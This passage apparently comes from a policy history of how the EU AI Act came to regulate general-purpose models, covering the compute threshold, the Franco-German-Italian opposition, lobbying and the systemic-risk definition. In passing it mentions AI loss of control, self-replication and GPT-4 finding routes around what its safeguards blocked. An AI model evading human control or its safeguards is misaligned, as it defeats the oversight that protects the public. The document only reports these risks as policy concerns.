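The presidency had therefore chosen stricter rules for fewer models. People worried about catastrophe could easily accept this if they thought only the most capable models could cause one, but people worried about bias had more to lose, since small models can be biased too. But the reports from October mention the burden on start-ups as a reason for tiers, and do not mention extinction.

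On 8 November, the two co-rapporteurs replied with a first set of criteria for identifying the most powerful models, Euractiv reported. Talks broke down two days later over objections from France, Germany and Italy. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre for foundation models, still listed the Commission and the Spanish presidency as supporters of two tiers.

### Where the compute threshold came from

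In July 2023, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, and 23 co-authors had published a paper called "Frontier AI Regulation". Some of the co-authors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another, Jess Whittlestone, had signed the Cambridge submission of 2021 on the Commission's original proposal. "Frontier AI Regulation" defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as the ability to help design chemical or biological weapons or to evade human control.

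The paper based a plan for regulation on a catastrophic-risk argument. It argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that models can spread quickly. It called for safety standards, requirements for developers to register and report to regulators, and powers to enforce the standards, possibly including licensing.

Such a plan needs a way to decide which models it covers. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* quotes a passage saying that "one simple approach" would be to assume that any foundation model above a certain amount of compute, "for example 10^26 FLOP", could be dangerous enough to be covered. The figure was an illustration and was not based on a measurement of when models become dangerous.

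How this idea reached the negotiators is less clear. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* concludes that the EU adopted the "simple" approach of the July paper, and credits the Centre for the Governance of AI with first suggesting compute as a measure. But its only source for the Centre's role is a study of trends in computing, so the credit is weak evidence of who persuaded whom. The timing does fit this account, since compute entered the EU debate late.

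The EU negotiators had probably taken up the idea of a compute threshold before the United States adopted one, since Google was already lobbying against such thresholds in Brussels in October 2023. President Biden's executive order of 30 October required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the July paper. The order may have made a compute threshold look more like normal regulation. The negotiators considered values from 10^21 to 10^26 and settled on 10^25 in December.

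### Why compute, and how much

The case for compute rests on a chain of correlations, set out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). As developers use more compute, a model's prediction errors fall in a regular pattern called a scaling law. Models with fewer errors tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or if the models pursue the wrong goals, and people rely on them more. The later correlations are weaker, and Heim and Koessler, who both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, accept that compute is a crude measure of capability and an even cruder one of risk.

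The advantages of a training-compute threshold are mostly practical. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and the company renting out the chips can check it without learning trade secrets. Training costs also rise with compute, so small companies fall below a high threshold. The threshold could therefore satisfy both those who feared dangerous capabilities and those who wanted to protect start-ups.

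For the language models of the time, a common estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

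| Threshold (FLOP) | 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Above | Above |
| 10^22 | Above | Above |
| 10^23 | Above | Above |
| 10^24 | Below | Above |
| 10^25 | Below | Above |
| 10^26 | Below | Below |

The Meta model used about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3, mostly because it was trained on 52 times as much data. It has only 2.3 times as many parameters, so a threshold based on parameters alone would have made the two models look much more alike.

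The choice of threshold greatly affected which models the rules would cover. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip often used for AI training in 2023, can do about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A single chip would reach 10^21 in just over five weeks, so a threshold at that level would have covered models from many university laboratories. Reaching 10^25 would take 1,000 such chips about a year, and reaching 10^26 in the same time would take about 10,000. Training would take longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

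OpenAI has not published the compute used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at around 2 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^25 therefore included GPT-4, which negotiators kept citing as their example, while 10^26 would have left it out. This probably explains the final number better than any evidence that models become dangerous at that point.

### Google's case against the tiers

Google made the most detailed case against this approach in an October 2023 position paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It preferred the Council's approach of regulating general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses. It wanted legislators to drop the category of general-purpose systems "at scale", arguing that nobody had identified a specific risk from such systems and that legislators could not write proportionate duties without one.

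Google rejected compute as a measure for several reasons:

- More compute goes with greater capability only if the model's architecture, training method and data stay the same. In practice, these change constantly, and small models such as Mistral 7B had performed surprisingly well.
- A developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, and so get much of the capability for less compute.
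- Two models can use equal compute while only one developer checks its data and tests for safety.

Google also opposed counting users. A model with few users could do great harm if those users made decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people might use another model for trivial tasks.

Google wanted regulators to test what models can do rather than inspect how they were built, much as regulators crash-test cars. But it admitted that such tests were still immature and that capability is not the same as risk. It accepted internal red-teaming but objected to compulsory outside testing before and after release, because there were too few qualified testers and they could learn competitors' secrets.

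Hub France IA went further and denied any correlation between compute and capability. That claim is hard to reconcile with scaling laws, and even Google accepted that scale and capability were correlated at the time.

Heim and Koessler's paper, published the following year, answers most of these points. It proposes using compute only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations would then determine which safeguards each model needs and would distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Evaluations, like crash tests, cannot replace the filter, because regulators must first know what to test, and nobody can test a model before it exists. Google preferred regulating only high-risk uses, but the Mozilla Foundation argued that some risks arise while a developer is building a model, and that the smaller companies using it may be unable to fix them.

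Google was right that a filter based on compute will miss some dangerous models. Heim and Koessler concede this, and suggest that other rules would cover some of those models. Google's objection is strongest against a law that treats compute as proof of danger. Under the AI Act, using more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train a model creates only a presumption, which the provider can contest.

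Google's fallback proposal was closer to the final law than its main one. If there had to be an extra tier, Google wanted it to be based on capabilities. The law would address new risks from new capabilities, and a code of practice would set out the details. The AI Act combines this approach with the compute threshold that Google opposed. Although Google was trying to limit the rules, it had accepted by October 2023 that new capabilities could bring new dangers.

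### The threshold since 2025

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, repeat the 10^25 presumption and add a lower threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits. By compute, GPT-3 would now count as a general-purpose model without systemic risk, while Meta's 405-billion-parameter model would fall under the 10^25 presumption.

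The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" in the guidelines, and governments were already pressing it to change the 10^25 threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both extinction-risk statements of 2023, was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without new legislation.

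The Commission seems not to have updated the threshold yet. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update and that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 2026) lists evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control among the panel's first areas of work and does not mention the threshold.

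Counts of the models above the threshold differ. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a website for technology professionals, reported 12 for April 2026, citing the research group Epoch AI. The website's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30, also citing Epoch AI. Such a large jump within weeks suggests a difference in counting more than a rush of new models. On either count, the threshold no longer covers only a handful of models.

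Heim and Koessler found that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If that pace continued, the threshold would have to rise 64-fold between December 2023 and December 2026, to about 6 × 10^26, to keep the same position relative to the largest models. Better training methods are a reason to lower it instead, because they let developers reach a given capability with less compute.

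Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests the threshold should rise as those models improve. The catastrophic-risk argument, however, is about absolute danger. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon in 2024 does not become harmless because a better model appears in 2026, although defences may have improved by then.

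Another weakness of the threshold is that a model can improve substantially after its main training run with little extra compute. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. But improvements made after the main run could raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If a developer used 5 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run and another 14% for fine-tuning, the total would be 5.7 × 10^24, well below the threshold, but the model could perform like one trained with between 2.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

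Under Recital 111 of the Act, the count should include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, whereas Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run. Since they wrote, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning after that run, so the recital's broader count matters more. Neither method counts the compute a finished model uses to work through a hard question, although using more can produce better answers. If a model below 10^25 became dangerous in this way, the Commission would have to designate it on other criteria.

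## The objection of France, Germany and Italy

Less than three weeks after the October trilogue, the EU's three largest economies turned against the tiers. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, trace the change to a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group on 9 November, where officials from several governments, led by France, Germany and Italy, objected to any rules for foundation models. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the talks two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Other accounts, such as Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), give the date as 10 November.

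Signs of this had appeared in October. After a Franco-German cabinet meeting that month, Chancellor Olaf Scholz said the two countries did not want to "affect the development of models in Europe", according to TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. Economy ministers from the three countries then met in Rome and promised to cut administrative burdens on companies. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in early November, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said "before regulating, we must innovate". This was still a reversal for France, because its presidency had drafted the Council's first duties for general-purpose AI in the spring of 2022.

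MEPs thought they had already compromised by giving up uniform duties for all foundation models. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, told TIME on 14 November that the Council seemed to want "basically nothing for the smaller models", which she called "an absolute no go". Benifei, the co-rapporteur, said the next day that leaving the matter to implementing acts might unblock the talks, but Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* quotes him as saying this was "not the desired scenario". The Council had postponed the question in 2022 by leaving it to implementing acts.

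### The joint non-paper

On Saturday 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a non-paper, which states a position without formally tabling it. The three governments argued that the AI Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". They therefore wanted the law's requirements to apply to general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, and not to the models they are built on. For the models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

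The mandatory part was a model card, a document in which a developer describes how a model works, what it can do and where it fails. The governments said a card might include the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations, studies of bias and the results of red-teaming for security. The cards would otherwise follow developers' own best practices. An AI governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the body would publish suspected violations.

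There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them after an observation period if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements and had not corrected breaches that others reported. It would first have to analyse the failures and assess the impact of a sanction system. A company that published an accurate model card for a dangerous model would have faced little risk of sanctions, whereas the Parliament's Article 28b would have required it to reduce the dangers it could foresee.

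The governments did not say which norms were untested, and they rejected the two-tier approach in a single sentence without giving a reason. Their alternative, codes of conduct that followed the principles of the G7's Hiroshima process, had hardly been tested either, since the G7's code for AI developers was less than three weeks old.

The non-paper does not mention extinction, weapons or loss of control. The closest it comes is a statement that the codes would ensure "the security of the foundation models against abuse", which could mean protecting a model from hackers or stopping people from using it to do harm.

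However, the same governments had acknowledged catastrophic risk elsewhere. On 1 November, all three signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of advanced models. As G7 members, they had also endorsed a voluntary code under which developers should watch for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for models that copy themselves. Their silence about such risks in the non-paper is therefore poor evidence that they dismissed them. They were willing to address these risks in declarations and voluntary codes but resisted binding duties. Still, the claim that the risk lies in how people apply models is hard to reconcile with a declaration about the dangers of the models' capabilities.

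### Does the risk lie in the model or in its use?

The case for regulating only applications is that a model does nothing until somebody uses it, and the dangers depend on the use. The same model can suggest recipes or rank job applicants. The company that chooses the use knows the setting and can take precautions, but the model's developer cannot foresee everything that others will build. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supported the non-paper partly for this reason. It also argued that a model's size does not indicate its risk.

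Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French start-up Mistral AI, compared language models to the programming language C in a statement that Willison, a software developer, quotes on his blog. Mensch said that people can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than the language. He argued that "nothing in their behaviour" justified treating language models differently.

Suppose a model has learned enough biology to help a person with little training produce and spread a dangerous virus. Someone who wants to regulate only the uses of AI can argue that the model harms nobody until that person acts, and that making a biological weapon is already a crime. The attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Much of the same knowledge helps people develop vaccines. Since the non-paper allowed rules for general-purpose systems, the law could also require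 a company running a chatbot to block dangerous requests.

This answer works only if a law-abiding company stands between the model and its user. Somebody building a weapon will not carry out a risk assessment, and can run the model without any chatbot company if its developer publishes it for download. Mistral had released its first model, Mistral 7B, in this way. Sifted reported in October 2023 that the model would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which models from Meta, OpenAI and Google refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said. He called Mistral's models "middleware", software on which others build products, which would make refusing such requests the job of whoever builds the product.

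Mensch's comparison with C also depends on how capable the model is. A programming language does not tell anyone how to write malware, so the programmer must already know. A sufficiently capable model could supply the knowledge that a would-be attacker lacks. The comparison holds up fairly well for a model that only repeats what a search engine would find, but it breaks down for one that can diagnose why an experiment failed and suggest the next step. Finding out which kind a model is requires testing it, ideally before release, and its developer is in the best position to do that.

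This example also poses difficulties for the case for regulating models. Legislators would have to define how much help with biology is too much, and developers did not yet have reliable tests for it. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), which represents technology companies, objected that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". The Spanish presidency had left this problem unsolved, since it wanted the Commission to define the criteria within 18 months of the law taking effect. The danger could still lie in the model itself, even if it was hard to measure.

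A rule about uses works well for discrimination in hiring, because an employer using a model to rank applicants knows the job and can check whether the model treats some groups worse. It is poorly suited to loss of control, where nobody would have chosen the harmful use. Some ordinary harms also occur before a model is used at all. The AI Now Institute's brief of April 2023, as TIME describes it, gave the example of developers violating people's privacy to collect training data. Anyone worried only about privacy therefore had a reason to reject the three governments' central claim.

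Even Aleph Alpha, a German developer that opposed model rules, had partly conceded the point. In October 2023 it joined two other start-ups and an industry group in a paper, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). They rejected a compute threshold but acknowledged that "very capable" models can pose increased risks. They proposed internal red-teaming for every foundation model and, for closed ones, regular testing by vetted outsiders before release, along with a system for managing "possible systemic risks". Developers who published their models and documentation would have no further duties. That exemption has the same weakness as LAION's case for open models. Publishing a model helps outsiders find bias or hidden flaws, but in the virus example it would increase the risk.

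### The industrial case

The three governments defended their position mainly as industrial policy. Mistral raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding in spring 2023, and Aleph Alpha announced $500 million in funding that autumn. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, said at Aleph Alpha's press conference, "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much."

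Supporters of this view argued that American companies were already ahead in computing power, money, data and talent, and that new duties would slow Europe's attempt to catch up. Habeck warned that very large companies could comply with rules that smaller ones, such as Aleph Alpha, might struggle to meet. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned part of it, said in October that the Act could "kill" the company.

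Stanford CRFM estimated the cost of each item in its own compromise proposal. It judged that most of the transparency duties would cost developers very little, because they already recorded the information for business reasons. It expected the duties covering data sources, data summaries and risk descriptions to cost somewhat more. The estimates left out legal staff, which could be a significant expense for a start-up. The researchers also challenged companies to say which duties were especially onerous.

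The argument about start-ups is weakest against the upper tier. According to Kohn and van Neerven, the stricter duties would mainly have affected the leading developers, most of them outside Europe. The tiers could have given Mistral and Aleph Alpha an advantage over their American rivals. But the two companies may have expected to build models large enough for the upper tier. They also had reason to dislike the lower tier, where the Spanish draft required every developer to prove that it complied with copyright law.

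### Evidence of lobbying

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" by using their access to the French and German governments. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including with Scholz and Habeck. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, was a guest at the cabinet's August retreat. In papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models, which became the German government's position.

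As a French minister in 2022, O had said "we need more regulation", even if that meant Europe and the United States had different rules. But in June 2023 he helped start the open letter in which business leaders attacked the Parliament's rules. He and Mensch sat on the government's advisory committee on generative AI, alongside representatives of Google and Meta. The Observatory also quotes Stanislas Polu, the founder of the French start-up Dust, who attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Polu wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. The quotation does not mention the AI Act, and Macron was also announcing money for AI companies in June 2023.

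None of this shows that the governments would have acted differently without the lobbying. The German state of Baden-Württemberg already used Aleph Alpha's software, and the federal digital minister hoped to adopt the same system, so the government had its own interest in the company's success. The argument for regulating applications rather than the technology was also older than both companies' campaigns. Microsoft asked the Commission in March 2023 for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to meeting minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory. The non-paper used similar wording, but the Commission had already built its 2021 proposal on the same idea.

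In a position paper of 13 October, Microsoft accepted rules for the most capable models and wanted to exempt the rest. The three governments' non-paper went further by opposing binding rules for any model, so the big American companies were not simply speaking through them. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, of which 84 were with industry. Yet the Commission supported two tiers, so the number of meetings does not reliably show whose position prevailed.

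In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying. Mensch had told TIME that regulating applications alone was the only way to prevent "US regulatory capture" in Europe. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The overlap makes the question reasonable, but Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules.

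### Replies from researchers and small firms

In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute added weapons to its public case for model rules, arguing that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, building weapons or spreading pathogens. It compared the claim that risk lies only in use to the American slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. It said that restrictions on developing and distributing a technology can reduce the harm even when the technology falls into the wrong hands. The reply did not mention extinction, and much of it repeated the institute's older arguments about bias, reliability and the burden on downstream companies.

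FLI also criticized the proposed method. It argued that requiring model cards, which Google researchers had introduced in 2019, would change little because many developers already published them. The cards relied on developers' assessments of their own models. Companies could also leave a voluntary code, as X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's code on disinformation.

*Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, came closest to a full catastrophic-risk argument. It warned that foundation models could soon pose a serious risk of misuse "and perhaps even loss of control". It compared regulating only applications to inspecting the rooms of a building while ignoring its design. It too argued on grounds of fairness, saying the three governments would leave smaller businesses under government rules while the largest developers regulated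 themselves.

On 28 November, a group of AI experts including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wrote to the German government, warning that a weakened or failed Act would be "a historic failure". As the Dutch magazine Computable summarised it, the letter made two arguments. The first was that small and medium-sized companies could not afford the liability and compliance costs of building on an unsafe model. The second was that only a model's developer knows its training data, safeguards and likely weaknesses, so if the developer does not reduce the risks, nobody will, and millions of people could be less safe. In that summary, neither argument depended on extinction, although Hinton and Bengio had both signed the extinction statement in May.

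Other replies were based mostly on fairness, rights or democracy. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 small technology businesses, wanted duties on foundation models because its members would otherwise carry the burden. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) cited the alliance and accused the three governments of representing "non-European interests". Amnesty International defended the Act as a protection for human rights. An opinion article in Le Monde (2023) warned of a wave of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents that could threaten democracies.

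The German AI Association (2023), an ally of the three governments that represents more than 400 companies, accepted part of the argument about small firms. It supported the governments' focus on applications and opposed the tiers, but admitted that without good documentation from developers, companies using the models would face a liability risk that they "cannot adequately manage". It therefore supported a defined minimum of binding duties on model developers.

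Tudorache also defended model rules without relying on fears of extinction. He told Le Monde (2023) in October that large companies had an interest in focusing the conversation on distant, existential risks because this drew attention from more immediate problems. Corporate Europe Observatory held a similar view. Some of those campaigning to save the rules for foundation models therefore thought that talk of extinction helped the companies they wanted to regulate.

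Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, reports a YouGov poll in which more than two-thirds of respondents in France, Germany, Italy and Spain supported regulating foundation models. More than 80% wanted the companies that create AI models, rather than the businesses that use them, to be liable for damage. Control AI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, commissioned the poll, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

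### The last days before the final trilogue

On 19 November, the Commission offered a compromise that kept two tiers but relied on non-binding codes. Negotiators discussed it two days later, and Axel Voss said that the Parliament could not accept the three governments' own proposal. The next technical meeting, on 27 November, ended without progress on foundation models. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, the Spanish presidency made clear that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

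MEPs would accept a code if the law also contained basic duties, such as giving technical information to the companies building on a model. For models that posed systemic risks, they wanted binding rules on evaluation, testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact. A future AI Office might examine the documentation and evaluate the models. MEPs also suggested excluding models used in basic research, and writing criteria that the EU could update as the technology changed.

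On 1 December, national ambassadors were due to discuss a revised negotiating mandate on foundation models. Shortly before the meeting, Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach. The final trilogue was to start on 6 December.

### Where the governments and companies stand now

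All three governments accepted the finished law in 2024. France and Germany later sought a higher compute threshold, which would still leave the upper tier in place. Germany has passed its national implementing law, with the upper house consenting on 10 July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law*. Euro Security's *AI Regulation* reports that Germany is also setting up an institute to assess the opportunities and risks of modern AI. Italy passed its own AI law in September 2025, to be applied in line with the EU's.

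Mistral and Aleph Alpha softened their opposition after they saw the final text. Mensch called the Act "perfectly manageable" in early 2024, and Andrulis said the current version was "fine". Mensch still thinks the law may have been premature and too focused on technology, but he said in MLex's *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* that regulation was not Europe's biggest problem. In July 2025, Mistral was among nearly 50 companies that asked for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act, as Agence Europe reported in *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Both start-ups nevertheless signed the Code of Practice that summer.

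Mensch still rejects the catastrophic-risk argument. In a May 2026 AFP interview published by Space War, he said there was "absolutely no sense" in the idea of artificial general intelligence running amok, because Mistral always deploys its models where it can unplug them. That answer applies better to a model running on a company's own servers than to one that anybody can download.

Hopes that Europe would produce several rivals to OpenAI faded quickly. By January 2025, well-funded start-ups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models, leaving Mistral as Europe's main contender, according to Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025). Cédric O has since founded and now runs an education company. He told the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, that it adapts AI models but does not produce them. The Digital SME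 Alliance had wanted the rules for model developers to protect businesses of this kind.

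## The December 2023 agreement on systemic risk

The agreement of 8 December 2023 combined the codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted with the binding duties that the Parliament insisted on. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have legal duties, and providers of models that pose "systemic risk" would have extra ones. Providers could show that they met these duties by following a code of practice. To explain systemic risk, the legislators mentioned biological weapons, models that copy themselves and problems of human control, none of which the Parliament had named in its rules for foundation models that June.

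### The compromise text

The Commission did not publish the compromise it first offered on 19 November, but two later drafts show its outline. On 28 November, the Spanish presidency sent national ambassadors a proposal in a note of the Council of the European Union. Another draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), has 6 December in its file name and marks its changes against "Commission compromise proposal v2". The two drafts share a title, a structure and many sentences, so the Commission probably wrote at least a large part of the 28 November text too.

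The presidency assured the ambassadors that the proposal contained "only very limited obligations". A provider could meet them by following a code that the Commission had approved. A provider that did not follow the code would have to show that it complied in some other adequate way, and could point to "self- or co-regulatory instruments". This wording was close to that of the three governments' non-paper. But the duties themselves were in the articles, so a provider that ignored them would be breaking the law.

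The November definition of systemic risk covered serious harm to "products, capital and services and the society as a whole", including risks to national security and public health. It did not mention fundamental rights. The presidency also gave a precautionary reason for singling out the most capable models, which was that their outputs "may not be known and understood" when developers release them. The drafters had removed that reason from the definitions by 6 December, and they had made several other changes:

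| | 28 November | 6 December | Law of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that puts a model in the upper tier by presumption | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Fundamental rights in the definition of systemic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Upper tier only | Upper tier only |
| Duty of adversarial testing | None | Upper tier | Upper tier |
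| Duty to address risks from a model's development | No | Upper tier | Upper tier |
| How the Commission can change the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act | Delegated act |
| Provider that does not follow the code | Shows other adequate means | Needs the Commission's approval for other means | Submits other means for the Commission to assess |

Most of these changes favoured the Parliament. It can veto a delegated act, whereas representatives of the national governments vote on implementing acts. The presidency had told the ambassadors that it would insist on implementing acts but might have to concede some of them. The change on model evaluation went against the Parliament, sparing most providers a duty that even the November text had contained.

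The addition of risks from "development" matters most for the catastrophic-risk argument, because many people who worry about loss of control think a model could become dangerous inside the laboratory, before anyone sells it.

### The final trilogue

The last trilogue began on 6 December and ended late on 8 December. Negotiators settled the main terms for general-purpose models early and spent much of the remaining time on police use of biometric surveillance. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, by the legal scholar Cornelia Kutterer, the presidency circulated a compromise on the models on 7 December, and the news service Contexte leaked it. Officials were still working on the wording in January.

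The Parliament kept binding duties in the law itself. In return, it gave up the core of Article 28b, and only providers in the upper tier now must reduce risks. The three governments got codes of practice and light rules for the smaller models that European start-ups were building. The Commission got a new AI Office and the sole power to supervise providers of general-purpose models. Legislators restated that power in their 2026 amendments (Council of the European Union, 2026).

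### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(65) contains the legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces. (The Future of Life Institute runs the website.) A systemic risk is one that

- is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models;
- has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
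- can spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer to the companies that build products on it.

The draft of 6 December required a risk to involve both wide reach and harmful effects. The legislators later replaced "and" with "or", so a model with few users can now pose a systemic risk if its foreseeable effects are serious enough. This change helps those worried about weapons, because a single user could start an epidemic. Kutterer points to a similar idea in a study of disinformation that the Commission published under the Digital Services Act. According to the study, the more dangerous a piece of content is, the smaller the audience it needs to become a systemic risk. Kutterer does not think the method transfers directly to AI models, but she sees it as a hint of how the Commission may reason.

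Read literally, the definition counts harm to public health only through its impact on the EU market, probably because the Act's legal basis is the single market. This excludes little, since any large epidemic would affect the market. The condition about the value chain could exclude more. It fits a flaw that hundreds of companies inherit from one model, as FLI had argued in 2022, but it is harder to apply to a model that escapes control before anybody has built a product on it.

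The other two conditions are each hard for different risks to meet. Bias and disinformation are easy to foresee, but it is doubtful that they are "specific" to the most advanced models, since small models produce them too. Loss of control is specific to very capable models but hard to foresee in any detail. Kutterer compared the definition with the risks OpenAI had listed for GPT-4, including bias, disinformation, weapons and cyberattacks, and found that most had already appeared in smaller models. The new risk was that GPT-4, when linked to other systems, could find dangerous alternatives to what its safeguards blocked. Self-replication was still hypothetical when she wrote in January 2024.

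The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it usually means that linked failures could bring down the whole financial system. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, who works for FLI, Gutierrez and colleagues point out that the AI Act uses it more loosely, for large-scale harm to society. They drew 13 categories of harm from 86 academic documents, including discrimination, damage to democracy, warfare and loss of control. They did not judge how plausible each one was, and their search terms included phrases such as "existential risk", which made loss of control likely to come up. They also concluded that systemic risks tend to build up gradually from several sources, which fits the erosion of public trust better than an engineered pandemic.

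### How a model enters the upper tier

Article 51 sets out two ways for a model to enter the upper tier, and both were unchanged as of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the Commission describes the compute threshold as "currently under review".

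According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. A provider can know in advance because training a large model takes planning and the computing power has to be reserved beforehand, as Recital 112 explains. The Commission may therefore learn of a model before its developer has finished training it. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the upper tier.

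A provider can argue in its notification that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its "specific characteristics", poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier. Kutterer traces this right of rebuttal to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, and notes that a platform designated under the Digital Services Act has to go to court instead. She suggests that legislators allowed it because they knew so little about the risks of advanced models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 require the provider to argue from the model's capabilities. On that reading, a provider could not leave the upper tier merely by pointing to good safeguards.

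When the Commission designates a model itself, it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or "biological sequences";
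- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

Most of these criteria measure size or popularity, but the mentions of biological sequences and autonomy are the clearest signs of the catastrophic-risk argument in the binding part of the law. Unlike a recital, the annex binds the Commission, though only to take these criteria into account. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if there are new reasons.

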